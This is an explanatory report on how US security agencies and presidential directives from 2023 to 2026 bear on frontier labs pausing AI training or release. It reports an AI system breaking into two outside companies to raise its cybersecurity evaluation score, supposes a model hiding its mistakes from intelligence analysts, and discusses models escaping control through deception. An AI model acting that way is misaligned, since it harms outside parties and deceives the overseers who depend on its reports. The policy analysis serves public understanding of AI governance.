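# US national-security agencies and a pause in frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

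## What a safety pause is and which agencies would respond to one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In the United States, a few companies known as frontier labs do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. To make a model, a lab first runs a learning program over a huge body of text and other data, a stage called pretraining. This produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The lab then refines the model's behavior, tests it and sells access to it. The US military and intelligence agencies buy that access, and many of their officials see frontier AI as a race with China, so a lab's decision to slow down matters to these agencies too.

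A voluntary safety pause is a company's decision, for safety reasons, to stop or delay training, releasing or supplying a model. One reason to pause is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. In 2026 an AI system broke into two outside technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the break-ins as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced his company to pause its model training.

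A lab that sees such behavior may not know what caused it, or whether a larger model would show a worse form of it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". He wants a slower pace for now, but he calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe companies could not.

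### Four kinds of pause

A training delay puts off the building of the next model while existing ones stay in use, so the agencies keep every model they already have and any loss comes later. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Administration officials believe they lead China by roughly six months, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report from August 2026 reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of that lead, but the national lead would shrink by that much only if the delayed company held it and no American rival filled the gap. An agency that fears Chinese theft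 also has reason to welcome time spent securing model weights.

In a release hold, a lab finishes a model but keeps it from the public or gives it to only a few users. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in computer code that attackers could use it to break into sensitive systems, and that the Trump administration also wanted access restricted. An agency may benefit from a release hold if it is one of the few users, because it then has a capability that foreign rivals lack. If the lab shuts the agency out too, its officials know that the tool exists but cannot use it, which is probably harder to accept than lacking a model nobody has built.

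A withdrawal is more disruptive, because the company disables or restricts a model that customers already use. The nearest case is Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to supply the military without assurances about domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though that dispute was about how the Pentagon used the model, not a fault in it. A withdrawal can interrupt operations already under way. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that analyzes intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. A recently departed senior official told the Times that shutting down government use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

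A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among several frontier labs to slow down together. The nearest example is only a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which AI workers, including OpenAI researchers, signed in July 2026. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. The argument for acting together is that a lab that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially while its competitors carry on, so the wider safety goal goes unmet. Fudan University has published an account of a report that makes this argument and proposes a pause across labs in several countries, subject to verification. A security agency can buy from another lab if one pauses, but if all the American labs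 pause, it has no other domestic supplier at the frontier, and its main concern becomes how the US compares with China.

### From support to override

Official responses to a pause fall on a five-step scale. The mildest is support, where the government endorses the pause or helps it along, for instance by moving a delivery date. The second is toleration, where the government lets the pause run without penalty, whether or not it approves. The third is public pressure. Some people inside the Trump administration have answered calls for a slowdown with the question "What about China?", but a company can hear that without changing its plans.

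Commercial punishment takes business away from the company. The Pentagon can already do this by designating a company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which can bar the supplier from defense work. It used this designation against Anthropic in 2026. The most extreme response is override, in which the government uses legal or contractual force to make a company resume or keep supplying. The law most often mentioned for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders first and demand information from industry.

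Punishing a company with a designation deprives the military of its product, and the Pentagon now has less of Anthropic's technology than it had before the dispute. A designation can therefore help get a paused model back only as a threat, or as a warning to other suppliers. Override maintains the agency's access to the product, so an agency that badly needed one particular model would have more reason to choose override.

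Toleration is the hardest step to identify from outside, because officials who say nothing about a pause may approve of it or may not care. The government can also restrict a model on its own initiative, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users of Mythos. That restriction falls outside the scale because no company's pause prompted it, but it is evidence that officials will sometimes give up access for security.

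### The agencies and what they want from AI

The president sets policy through executive orders and memoranda. The National Security Council, his forum and staff for security matters, coordinates the departments that carry it out. Under Trump, the White House has prioritized speed above all. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Klare) and called for dismantling regulatory barriers. By September 2026 the president also wanted the companies to regulate themselves. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A lab that pauses after finding misalignment is policing itself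 but not pressing ahead, and the signers got no public guidance on which would matter more.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The order does not mark a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations, but it explains several new names. In October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton, who oversees the spy agencies, would lead it, and Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it with him. The commission enforces competition law, which can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, so both leaders could have a say over a coordinated slowdown.

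The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, though formally changing the name still requires an act of Congress. Its leaders want the newest models fast and without conditions. One official told the Times that the department was using a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth holds that government officials, not corporate executives, decide how the military uses what it buys.

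On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI to the forces, the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to use the technology "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain." The office supports Maven and is responsible for getting such tools to troops "at speed and scale." A withdrawal by one of its suppliers would directly interrupt that work.

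The National Security Agency (NSA) belongs to the Defense Department but has interests of its own, since it both breaks into foreign communications and protects American military networks. Senior NSA officials argued that patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. Officials said the agency kept using the model on an "experimental" basis after the Pentagon had banned its maker. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the NSA also decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set through a classified process. Developers may voluntarily submit these models for review before release. The NSA might be quite comfortable with a release hold that did not restrict its own access.

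Less is public about the CIA. Its director, John Ratcliffe, has said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". This comparison is consistent with either supporting or opposing a pause, because a government that thinks of AI as a weapon wants to get it before its rivals do and to tightly control who else gets it.

The Commerce Department's testing institute, the civilian body in this group, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center, described it as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial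 AI. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). His examples do not include misalignment, so a lab that paused over it could not be sure that any government tester had instructions to investigate.

By November 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

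### Main dates

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- October 2024: Biden signs NSM-25, his memorandum on AI and national security.
- January 2025: Trump orders officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI.
- February 2026: Anthropic insists on two limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon goes on to declare it a supply-chain risk.
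- June 2026: Trump signs the order on covered frontier models and, days later, NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25. The government bars foreigners from Mythos for about two weeks.
- July 2026: AI workers sign the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- November 2026: Amodei discloses Anthropic's training delay.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

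No public document describes what a security agency would do if a frontier lab paused over misalignment, so the evidence is indirect, and some kinds are more useful than others.

Presidential directives are the best guide to intent. They bind officials and usually set deadlines, but they seldom bind companies. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes NSM-25 as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. An order to adopt AI quickly therefore implies that officials would dislike a pause, but it does not by itself give them power to end one. Directives also last only as long as a president wants them to.

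Contracts create duties that a court can enforce. A contract can oblige a lab to keep delivering a model it has already built, so contracts are good evidence about withdrawals. They are much weaker evidence about training delays, because a customer's right to a current model does not normally extend to the next one. Much of the text of defense contracts is also secret.

Officials can easily make statements and later abandon them. In May 2026 Trump scrapped a draft order that would have required labs to submit models for a safety review. Contrary to what the arguments made in May would have suggested, his government in June imposed on Mythos what the Times called the most heavy-handed controls the AI industry had ever seen, then lifted them two weeks later without a public explanation. Officials can also contradict each other at the same time. In August the Air Force told contractors that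 they could for now ignore its earlier instruction to remove Anthropic's products, while a Pentagon official insisted that the department's mandate to remove them was absolute.

Actions are stronger evidence than statements, because an agency loses something when it bans a supplier or gives up a tool. But such actions are rare, and each has its own causes. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over terms of use, which shows how far the department will go against a supplier but not whether it would go as far over a safety pause.

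Less information about these offices is also becoming public. The Commerce institute has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The Super Intelligence Office's website now lists only two leaders, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who runs the Maven program, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. If one of these offices objected privately to a lab's pause, the public might not learn of it for some time.

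## The Biden administration's orders on speed and safety, 2023 to 2024

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training frontier AI models. President Biden took a much milder step on October 30, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed officials to collect information about the training of such models. A year later he signed NSM-25, which directed the security agencies to adopt frontier AI faster and assigned the Commerce Department's AISI to test it for dangers.

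### The duty to report

Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is close to misalignment. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards against such uses.

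Companies had to describe any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done about those flaws. Until NIST issued guidance on this testing, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

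Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. The interim reporting threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. At a third of that speed, it would need about five weeks, so a six-month halt could have prevented its owner from completing about five reportable training runs. The Commerce Department could revise the thresholds after consulting the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and two other departments, which let the security agencies influence which companies had to report.

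Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information. The stated purpose was the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. A government lawyer trying to end a pause could cite the word "continuous", though the lab's lawyer could respond by citing "safe". In practice, the reporting section required labs only to provide information, not to carry out training runs. A lab that postponed a large run would have had to keep the government informed of its plans, so officials would probably have learned of the delay.

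The order came closest to controlling development in its section on weapons of mass destruction. Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people build such weapons. Sections 4.1 to 4.5 of the order, which cover testing standards, reporting, infrastructure, weapons and synthetic content, gave no agency the power to halt an American company's training run.

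The same part of the order also required the Pentagon to run a pilot project within 180 days that used AI, such as large language models, to help find and fix flaws in government networks. In 2026, NSA officials wanted to use Mythos for similar work.

### AISI's first agreements

The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST after the order. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. AISI and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and AISI would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

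The announced terms did not let AISI veto a release or guarantee it a minimum period to finish its tests. A lab could also decline to take part if it expected testing to delay its products. AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

### What NSM-25 set out to do

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed NSM-25, formally the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which he had requested in the 2023 order. The memorandum defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments.

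That definition is relative, unlike the order's fixed computing threshold, so a lab that paused for long enough while its rivals continued would no longer have a frontier model. Agencies instructed to obtain the most powerful systems would then turn to whichever company had moved ahead.

Biden set three objectives for the United States in NSM-25: to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to have its agencies use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to keep building a stable international framework for governing the technology. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that early strategy papers on nuclear and space technology directly inspired the drafters. These included NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms buildup in response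 to the Soviet nuclear program. CSIS calls the comparison imperfect because NSM-25 does not advocate an arms buildup, but the choice of precedents suggests that the drafters thought they were writing strategy for a long contest.

In the memorandum, Biden warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed" to use AI and to ensure that American AI was safe. He thus treated both slow adoption and unsafe technology as ways to fall behind. He added that without government support, American developers might soon be unable to match these competitors' research spending. Losing the technological edge would also "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", so by this reasoning a national slowdown would itself do some harm to safety. Amodei made a similar argument in 2026 when he rejected a general halt.

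To speed AI development, Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal authority to bring AI experts into the country. The office of the White House chief of staff had to coordinate faster permits for data centers and their power supply. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" to the national grid, which has a total generating capacity of 1,250 gigawatts, according to CSIS. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and one of the group's goals was to speed up purchasing.

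Other measures dealt with theft. Officials had 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities gave enough weight to foreign spying on American AI, and 180 days to identify weak points in the supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or model weights.

Some provisions of these orders would have made a pause easier for the agencies to accept. A lab that took extra weeks to secure its weights, as Anthropic did in 2026, would have been doing something NSM-25 encouraged. The working group on purchasing also had to seek access to "a wide range of AI systems", which would have made the agencies less dependent on any one lab. Biden sought to keep the United States from losing ground through shortages of talent, power and computing, slow purchasing and foreign theft, but he did not list a company's own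 caution as a cause.

### Testing a model and reporting a danger

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), a senior official described NSM-25 as "a formal charter" for AISI. The institute became the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, before or after release. Its unclassified tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. The NSA would run classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks.

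AISI's first assignment was to seek, within 180 days, voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". Testers had to find out whether each model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the making of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models with such abilities. A lab worried about losing control of its model would have wanted to know the same things.

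| Agency | Task under NSM-25 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of offensive cyber abilities | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
| AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
| AISI | Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | April 22, 2025 |
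| Energy Department | Complete its first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
| AISI | Send the president its first report on findings | July 21, 2025 |

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, before any of these deadlines. When the memorandum appeared, the American Institute of Physics pointed out that most of the timetable would fall to the next administration.

If AISI's testers had found that an unreleased model could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, they would have sent the results to the national security adviser, other relevant agencies and the developer, along with any fixes they thought appropriate before release. If AISI or another agency had decided that people could use the model to significantly harm public safety, AISI would have told the developer and passed on any recommendations for reducing the risk. The company would still have decided whether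 to release the model. At least once a year, AISI would have reported to the president on its findings, whether it had judged fixes necessary and how well they had worked.

The Energy Department's yearly assessment had to go slightly further and recommend whether "corrective action" was necessary, including action to protect nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That act has legal force of its own, but NSM-25 added nothing to it.

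### No power to stop a model

The unclassified text, which AGORA reproduces, has no clause that lets an agency stop a company from training or releasing a model, or that asks a company to wait. It also does not protect a company that stops voluntarily or instruct agencies to persuade it to resume.

The classified annex could contain more, although an official on the press call said it mainly concerned threats from adversaries. NSM-25 also left every agency's existing legal powers in place and created no rights enforceable in court. An agency with authority under another law could therefore still have used that authority against a paused lab, and the lab could not have relied on NSM-25 in its defense.

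A reporter on the call asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' safety commitments binding, so that they did not depend on "the whims of these CEOs". The official replied that Congress was considering several proposals, and that the memorandum was mostly about commitments the government was making for itself.

Those commitments appear in a companion framework issued the same day, which bound agencies, not developers. According to AGORA's copy, agencies could not use AI to remove humans from decisions critical to a president starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data for military action, agencies first had to test the system in realistic conditions. They were not supposed to use it if it failed or if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

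The framework could therefore have led an agency to stop using a model on safety grounds while the model's maker kept selling it to everyone else. But an agency's chief AI officer could waive a required safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". According to *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the agencies were "left to police themselves".

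The agencies had only partial guidance on the withdrawal of a model. NSM-25 told the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to recommend ways of sharing information when a contractor's system showed safety risks. Agencies would thus have told each other about a fault, but each would have had to decide for itself whether to stop using the model, and what to do if the lab withdrew it.

### Room for a pause, or leadership above all

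Sullivan presented the memorandum to military and intelligence officers at the National Defense University on the day of its release. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he told them that America's lead was "not guaranteed" and that they had to deploy AI faster than the country's rivals. He wanted the agencies to use the most advanced systems "just after they're developed". He also supported testing those systems before their public release.

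He saw no conflict between these aims. He argued that safety work would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because people are slow to experiment with and adopt systems they doubt. His example was the early railroads, where safety standards gave operators the confidence to run trains faster. CSIS adds that clear rules reassure officials who worry about breaking regulations they don't know about.

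This is a persuasive account of how agencies adopt technology, but it does not help much with a lab that has found signs of misalignment and cannot explain them. Railroads could adopt a standard once engineers knew what made a line safe. Such a lab has no standard to adopt, so the careful course is to spend time looking for the cause. Sullivan did not discuss that case. He said the government had to be ready for the full range of expert forecasts, from exponential growth to a plateau, but the slowdowns he had in mind came from the technology reaching its limits, not from a company choosing to wait.

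NSM-25 still arguably left room for a pause. Testing a model before release has little point unless the developer might change it or hold it back in response, and fixing a serious fault takes time. The memorandum's definition of AI safety covered harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models", so a pause over misalignment would have fitted the administration's idea of safety. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 list of risks did not include unintended model behavior. Sullivan also favored talking to China about AI risk and mentioned a first meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2024. A slowdown across countries would need such a channel, though he described its purpose as understanding risks and countering misperceptions, not agreeing on limits.

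Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the Biden policy as "cautious governance first", a label that fits the companion framework better than NSM-25 as a whole. Even in the section on safety, Biden justified testing partly as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership", and he made it government policy "to promote progress, innovation, and competition in domestic AI development". Hanna Dohmen, a research analyst at Georgetown University, wrote in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* that the memorandum was partly intended to stop rivals like China from undermining American competitiveness.

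In The Jakarta Post's *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024), officials acknowledged a tension between countering adversaries' military use of AI and protecting civil rights. The tension they described did not involve whether to build the next model at all.

In its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, welcomed AISI's stronger role but cautioned against "a purely competitive approach". It also asked the government to replace voluntary commitments with "compulsory requirements".

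NSM-25's overall aim is better read as leadership. But this was an aim for the country, and Biden did not make it a duty for any one company. Briefly delaying a release after a worrying test would have fit the system he set up. Officials would probably have tolerated a training delay at a single lab, since its American competitors would have kept working and NSM-25 gave officials no way to end the delay. A long slowdown by all the American labs together would have contradicted the policy of promoting progress and competition, and the agencies could have cited the text as good grounds for opposing it.

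### Revocation

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the rescinding order as Executive Order 14148. NSM-25 remained formally in force until June 5, 2026, when Trump rescinded it and its "associated guidance" by signing its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

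## The Trump administration's directives on winning the AI race

On January 23, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a much shorter one. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify anything that might hinder that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, and grant any exemptions they could in the meantime.

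Under the revoked order, labs had to report large training runs. After the revocation, no presidential order required the Commerce Department to collect labs' training plans, so officials were less likely to learn that a lab had postponed a large run. Trump wanted to remove barriers created by the government's own policies and directives. He did not mention companies that choose to slow down, and he gave no agency a way to make them speed up. The main practical requirement in his order was an action plan within 180 days.

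### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the names of Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They likened the race for AI dominance to the space race and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. They reasoned that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

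This argument is about a whole national industry, and a delay of a few weeks at one lab would hardly affect that industry, but a long coordinated slowdown could. The three officials also asked the State and Commerce departments to oppose "burdensome regulations" in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7. A slowdown across several countries would need an international body or agreement to set its terms, and American diplomats following the plan would probably have resisted such an arrangement.

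The plan consists of recommendations to agencies, none of which would require a company to train, release or keep supplying a model. The officials came closest to addressing this in a passage on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They wanted the government to encourage such models, but they wrote that the decision whether and how to release a model "is fundamentally up to the developer". Taken literally, that includes a decision to hold back a release. But the remark was part of an argument about openness, and it did not keep the administration from restricting Mythos a year later.

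Other recommendations would help a lab that had paused to look into misalignment. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. They recommended that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, start a program on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), AI control systems and resistance to attack. They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test models for weaknesses, including in "use control".

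The officials wanted the research because unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake". An agency that accepts this has some cause to be patient with a lab that is trying to explain a model's behavior, since the agency would benefit from the explanation. But the officials' aim was for the military to use AI more fully, and they did not suggest that anyone should wait for the results before building the next model.

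America's AI Action Plan gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, the job of working with developers to evaluate frontier models for security risks, including cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. According to the plan, because the United States was ahead, dangers found in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. An agency could value a hold on a model's release for the same reason, provided that government testers had access to the model during the hold. CAISI was also supposed to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. The plan did not instruct CAISI to check whether American models could escape their makers' control, although Biden had put "system autonomy" on the same center's list of risks.

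The plan recommends that the Pentagon seek agreements with cloud providers, operators of computing infrastructure and other companies to "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency. The Pentagon would therefore get priority only from companies that had signed such an agreement. Defense One (2025) described the recommendation more strongly, reporting that the plan "grants" the Pentagon priority access to commercial cloud computing in times of crisis.

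Even with an agreement in place, the Pentagon would get access only to computers. It could use machines left idle by a training delay to run models it already had, but the recommendation would not require the lab's researchers to train a new one. In a war, priority access might cause a training delay if the military took over machines that a lab had been renting for its next run.

The plan would also have helped officials see what the United States stood to lose from a slowdown. It called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to assess jointly and regularly how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI for national security. It also called for more intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Officials who oppose a pause usually ask what China is doing, and these reports would give them an answer. The reports could also weaken their objection if they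 showed that China was further behind than people feared.

### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, the Department of War (2026) sent its senior leaders a strategy memorandum. It was one of three coordinated memoranda that day, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a "wartime-speed agenda". In the strategy memorandum, Secretary of War Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set deadlines, writing that military AI was "going to be a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins".

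Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers would take that phrase to mean misalignment, a problem that might lead a lab to pause. If Hegseth meant it that way, this is the bluntest statement in any of the administration's directives that worry about misalignment is no reason to wait. But he did not define the phrase, and the sentences around it are about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant imperfect agreement among the department's offices. In either case, he was addressing how quickly the Pentagon fields AI, not whether a company should train a new model.

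The most specific deadline required the department to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He ordered its AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors to meet the deadline, and he made meeting it "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. According to one official, the department later deployed Google's Gemini well within that limit.

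The Pentagon's 30-day deadline starts at a model's public release, so delaying training or release also delays the deadline. A lab that holds a model back from everyone therefore does not violate the rule. A lab that sold a new model to the public but kept it from the military for two months would violate it, and could lose future business to a rival that delivered sooner.

Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about system design. He wanted program managers to buy systems with modular interfaces so that the department could replace a component "at commercial velocity" without help from the original contractor. This would make the withdrawal of an AI model less damaging, because a military system that can use any of several models can keep working without one of them.

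Other parts of the strategy would make a supplier's withdrawal of a model more damaging, because they would move more of the department's work onto these models. One of its seven "Pace-Setting Projects", GenAI.mil, was meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every level of classification. Another, Agent Network, would use AI agents in managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Each project had to hold its first demonstration within six months, and every military department and combatant command had 30 days to name at least three follow-on projects of its own.

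Most of the obstacles Hegseth wanted to remove were internal, such as slow security approvals, contracting, and testing and certification. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that was not in a statute. But he also named one that companies create, which Executive Order 14179 had not done. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. Such language governs what the Pentagon may do with a model it has, but does not by itself oblige a lab to keep supplying that model or to build another.

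### NSPM-11 clause by clause

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies. He addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the government's main testing center for commercial AI.

The table applies the memorandum's main clauses to each kind of pause.

| Clause | Training delay | Release hold | Withdrawal | Coordinated slowdown |
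|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest models "without delay" | No model exists to supply | Agencies may seek early access but cannot demand it | Conflicts with the aim of broad access | Agencies keep current models and get nothing newer |
| No disabling, degrading or material changes without approval | Does not apply | Applies only if agencies already depend on the model | Direct conflict | Applies only if labs also withdraw models |
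| Steerable and controllable systems | Compatible | Compatible | Supports withdrawal of a misaligned model | Compatible |
| Termination for a repeated pattern | Weak grounds | Weak grounds, stronger if a lab keeps shutting agencies out | Grounds if a lab does it repeatedly | Would cost the government several suppliers at once |
| Several vendors | Rivals may fill the gap | Rivals may fill the gap | Rivals can replace the model after a switch | Little help |

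The clause on speed directs agencies to work with industry to make "the most advanced frontier models" available to their staff "without delay". A later clause gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to speed up purchasing and close the gap between "what is available to the public" and what their own staff have. An unreleased model does not widen that gap. During a hold on releases, an official could still argue that a finished model is the most advanced one and that agencies should have it at once. The speed clause calls for partnership with the lab, however, and gives the official no power to take the model if the lab refuses.

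#### Switching off a model in use

The Trump administration requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system the military relies on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, even if a contract makes doing so a breach. To remove that "capability", an agency would need a copy of the weights on machines that the lab does not control. Trump did not explain what "other means" he had in mind.

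The memorandum is also slightly unclear about what the government can approve. The words about approval directly follow "materially modify", so a strict reader could conclude that the government can approve only modifications and that disabling a system is forbidden outright. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies "prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying. This reading is more sensible, since agencies must sometimes want a faulty system turned off.

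Suppose a lab discovers that a model used by intelligence analysts has been hiding its mistakes. The policy allows the lab to tell the agency and ask to turn the model off, but the clause is meant to prevent the lab from turning it off first and explaining afterward. The lab would also need approval for a repair that noticeably changes the model's behavior. The public text has no emergency exception and sets no deadline for the agency to answer, so a lab that thought the danger urgent might have to choose between waiting and breaking its contract.

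The clause applies regardless of the company's motive, so retiring an old model to save money would conflict with it as much as withdrawing a dangerous one. It protects only systems that people "depend on for their missions", so an agency that was just trying out a model would have a weaker claim. A lab could also withdraw the public version of a model without conflicting with NSPM-11, as long as it left the military's copy running.

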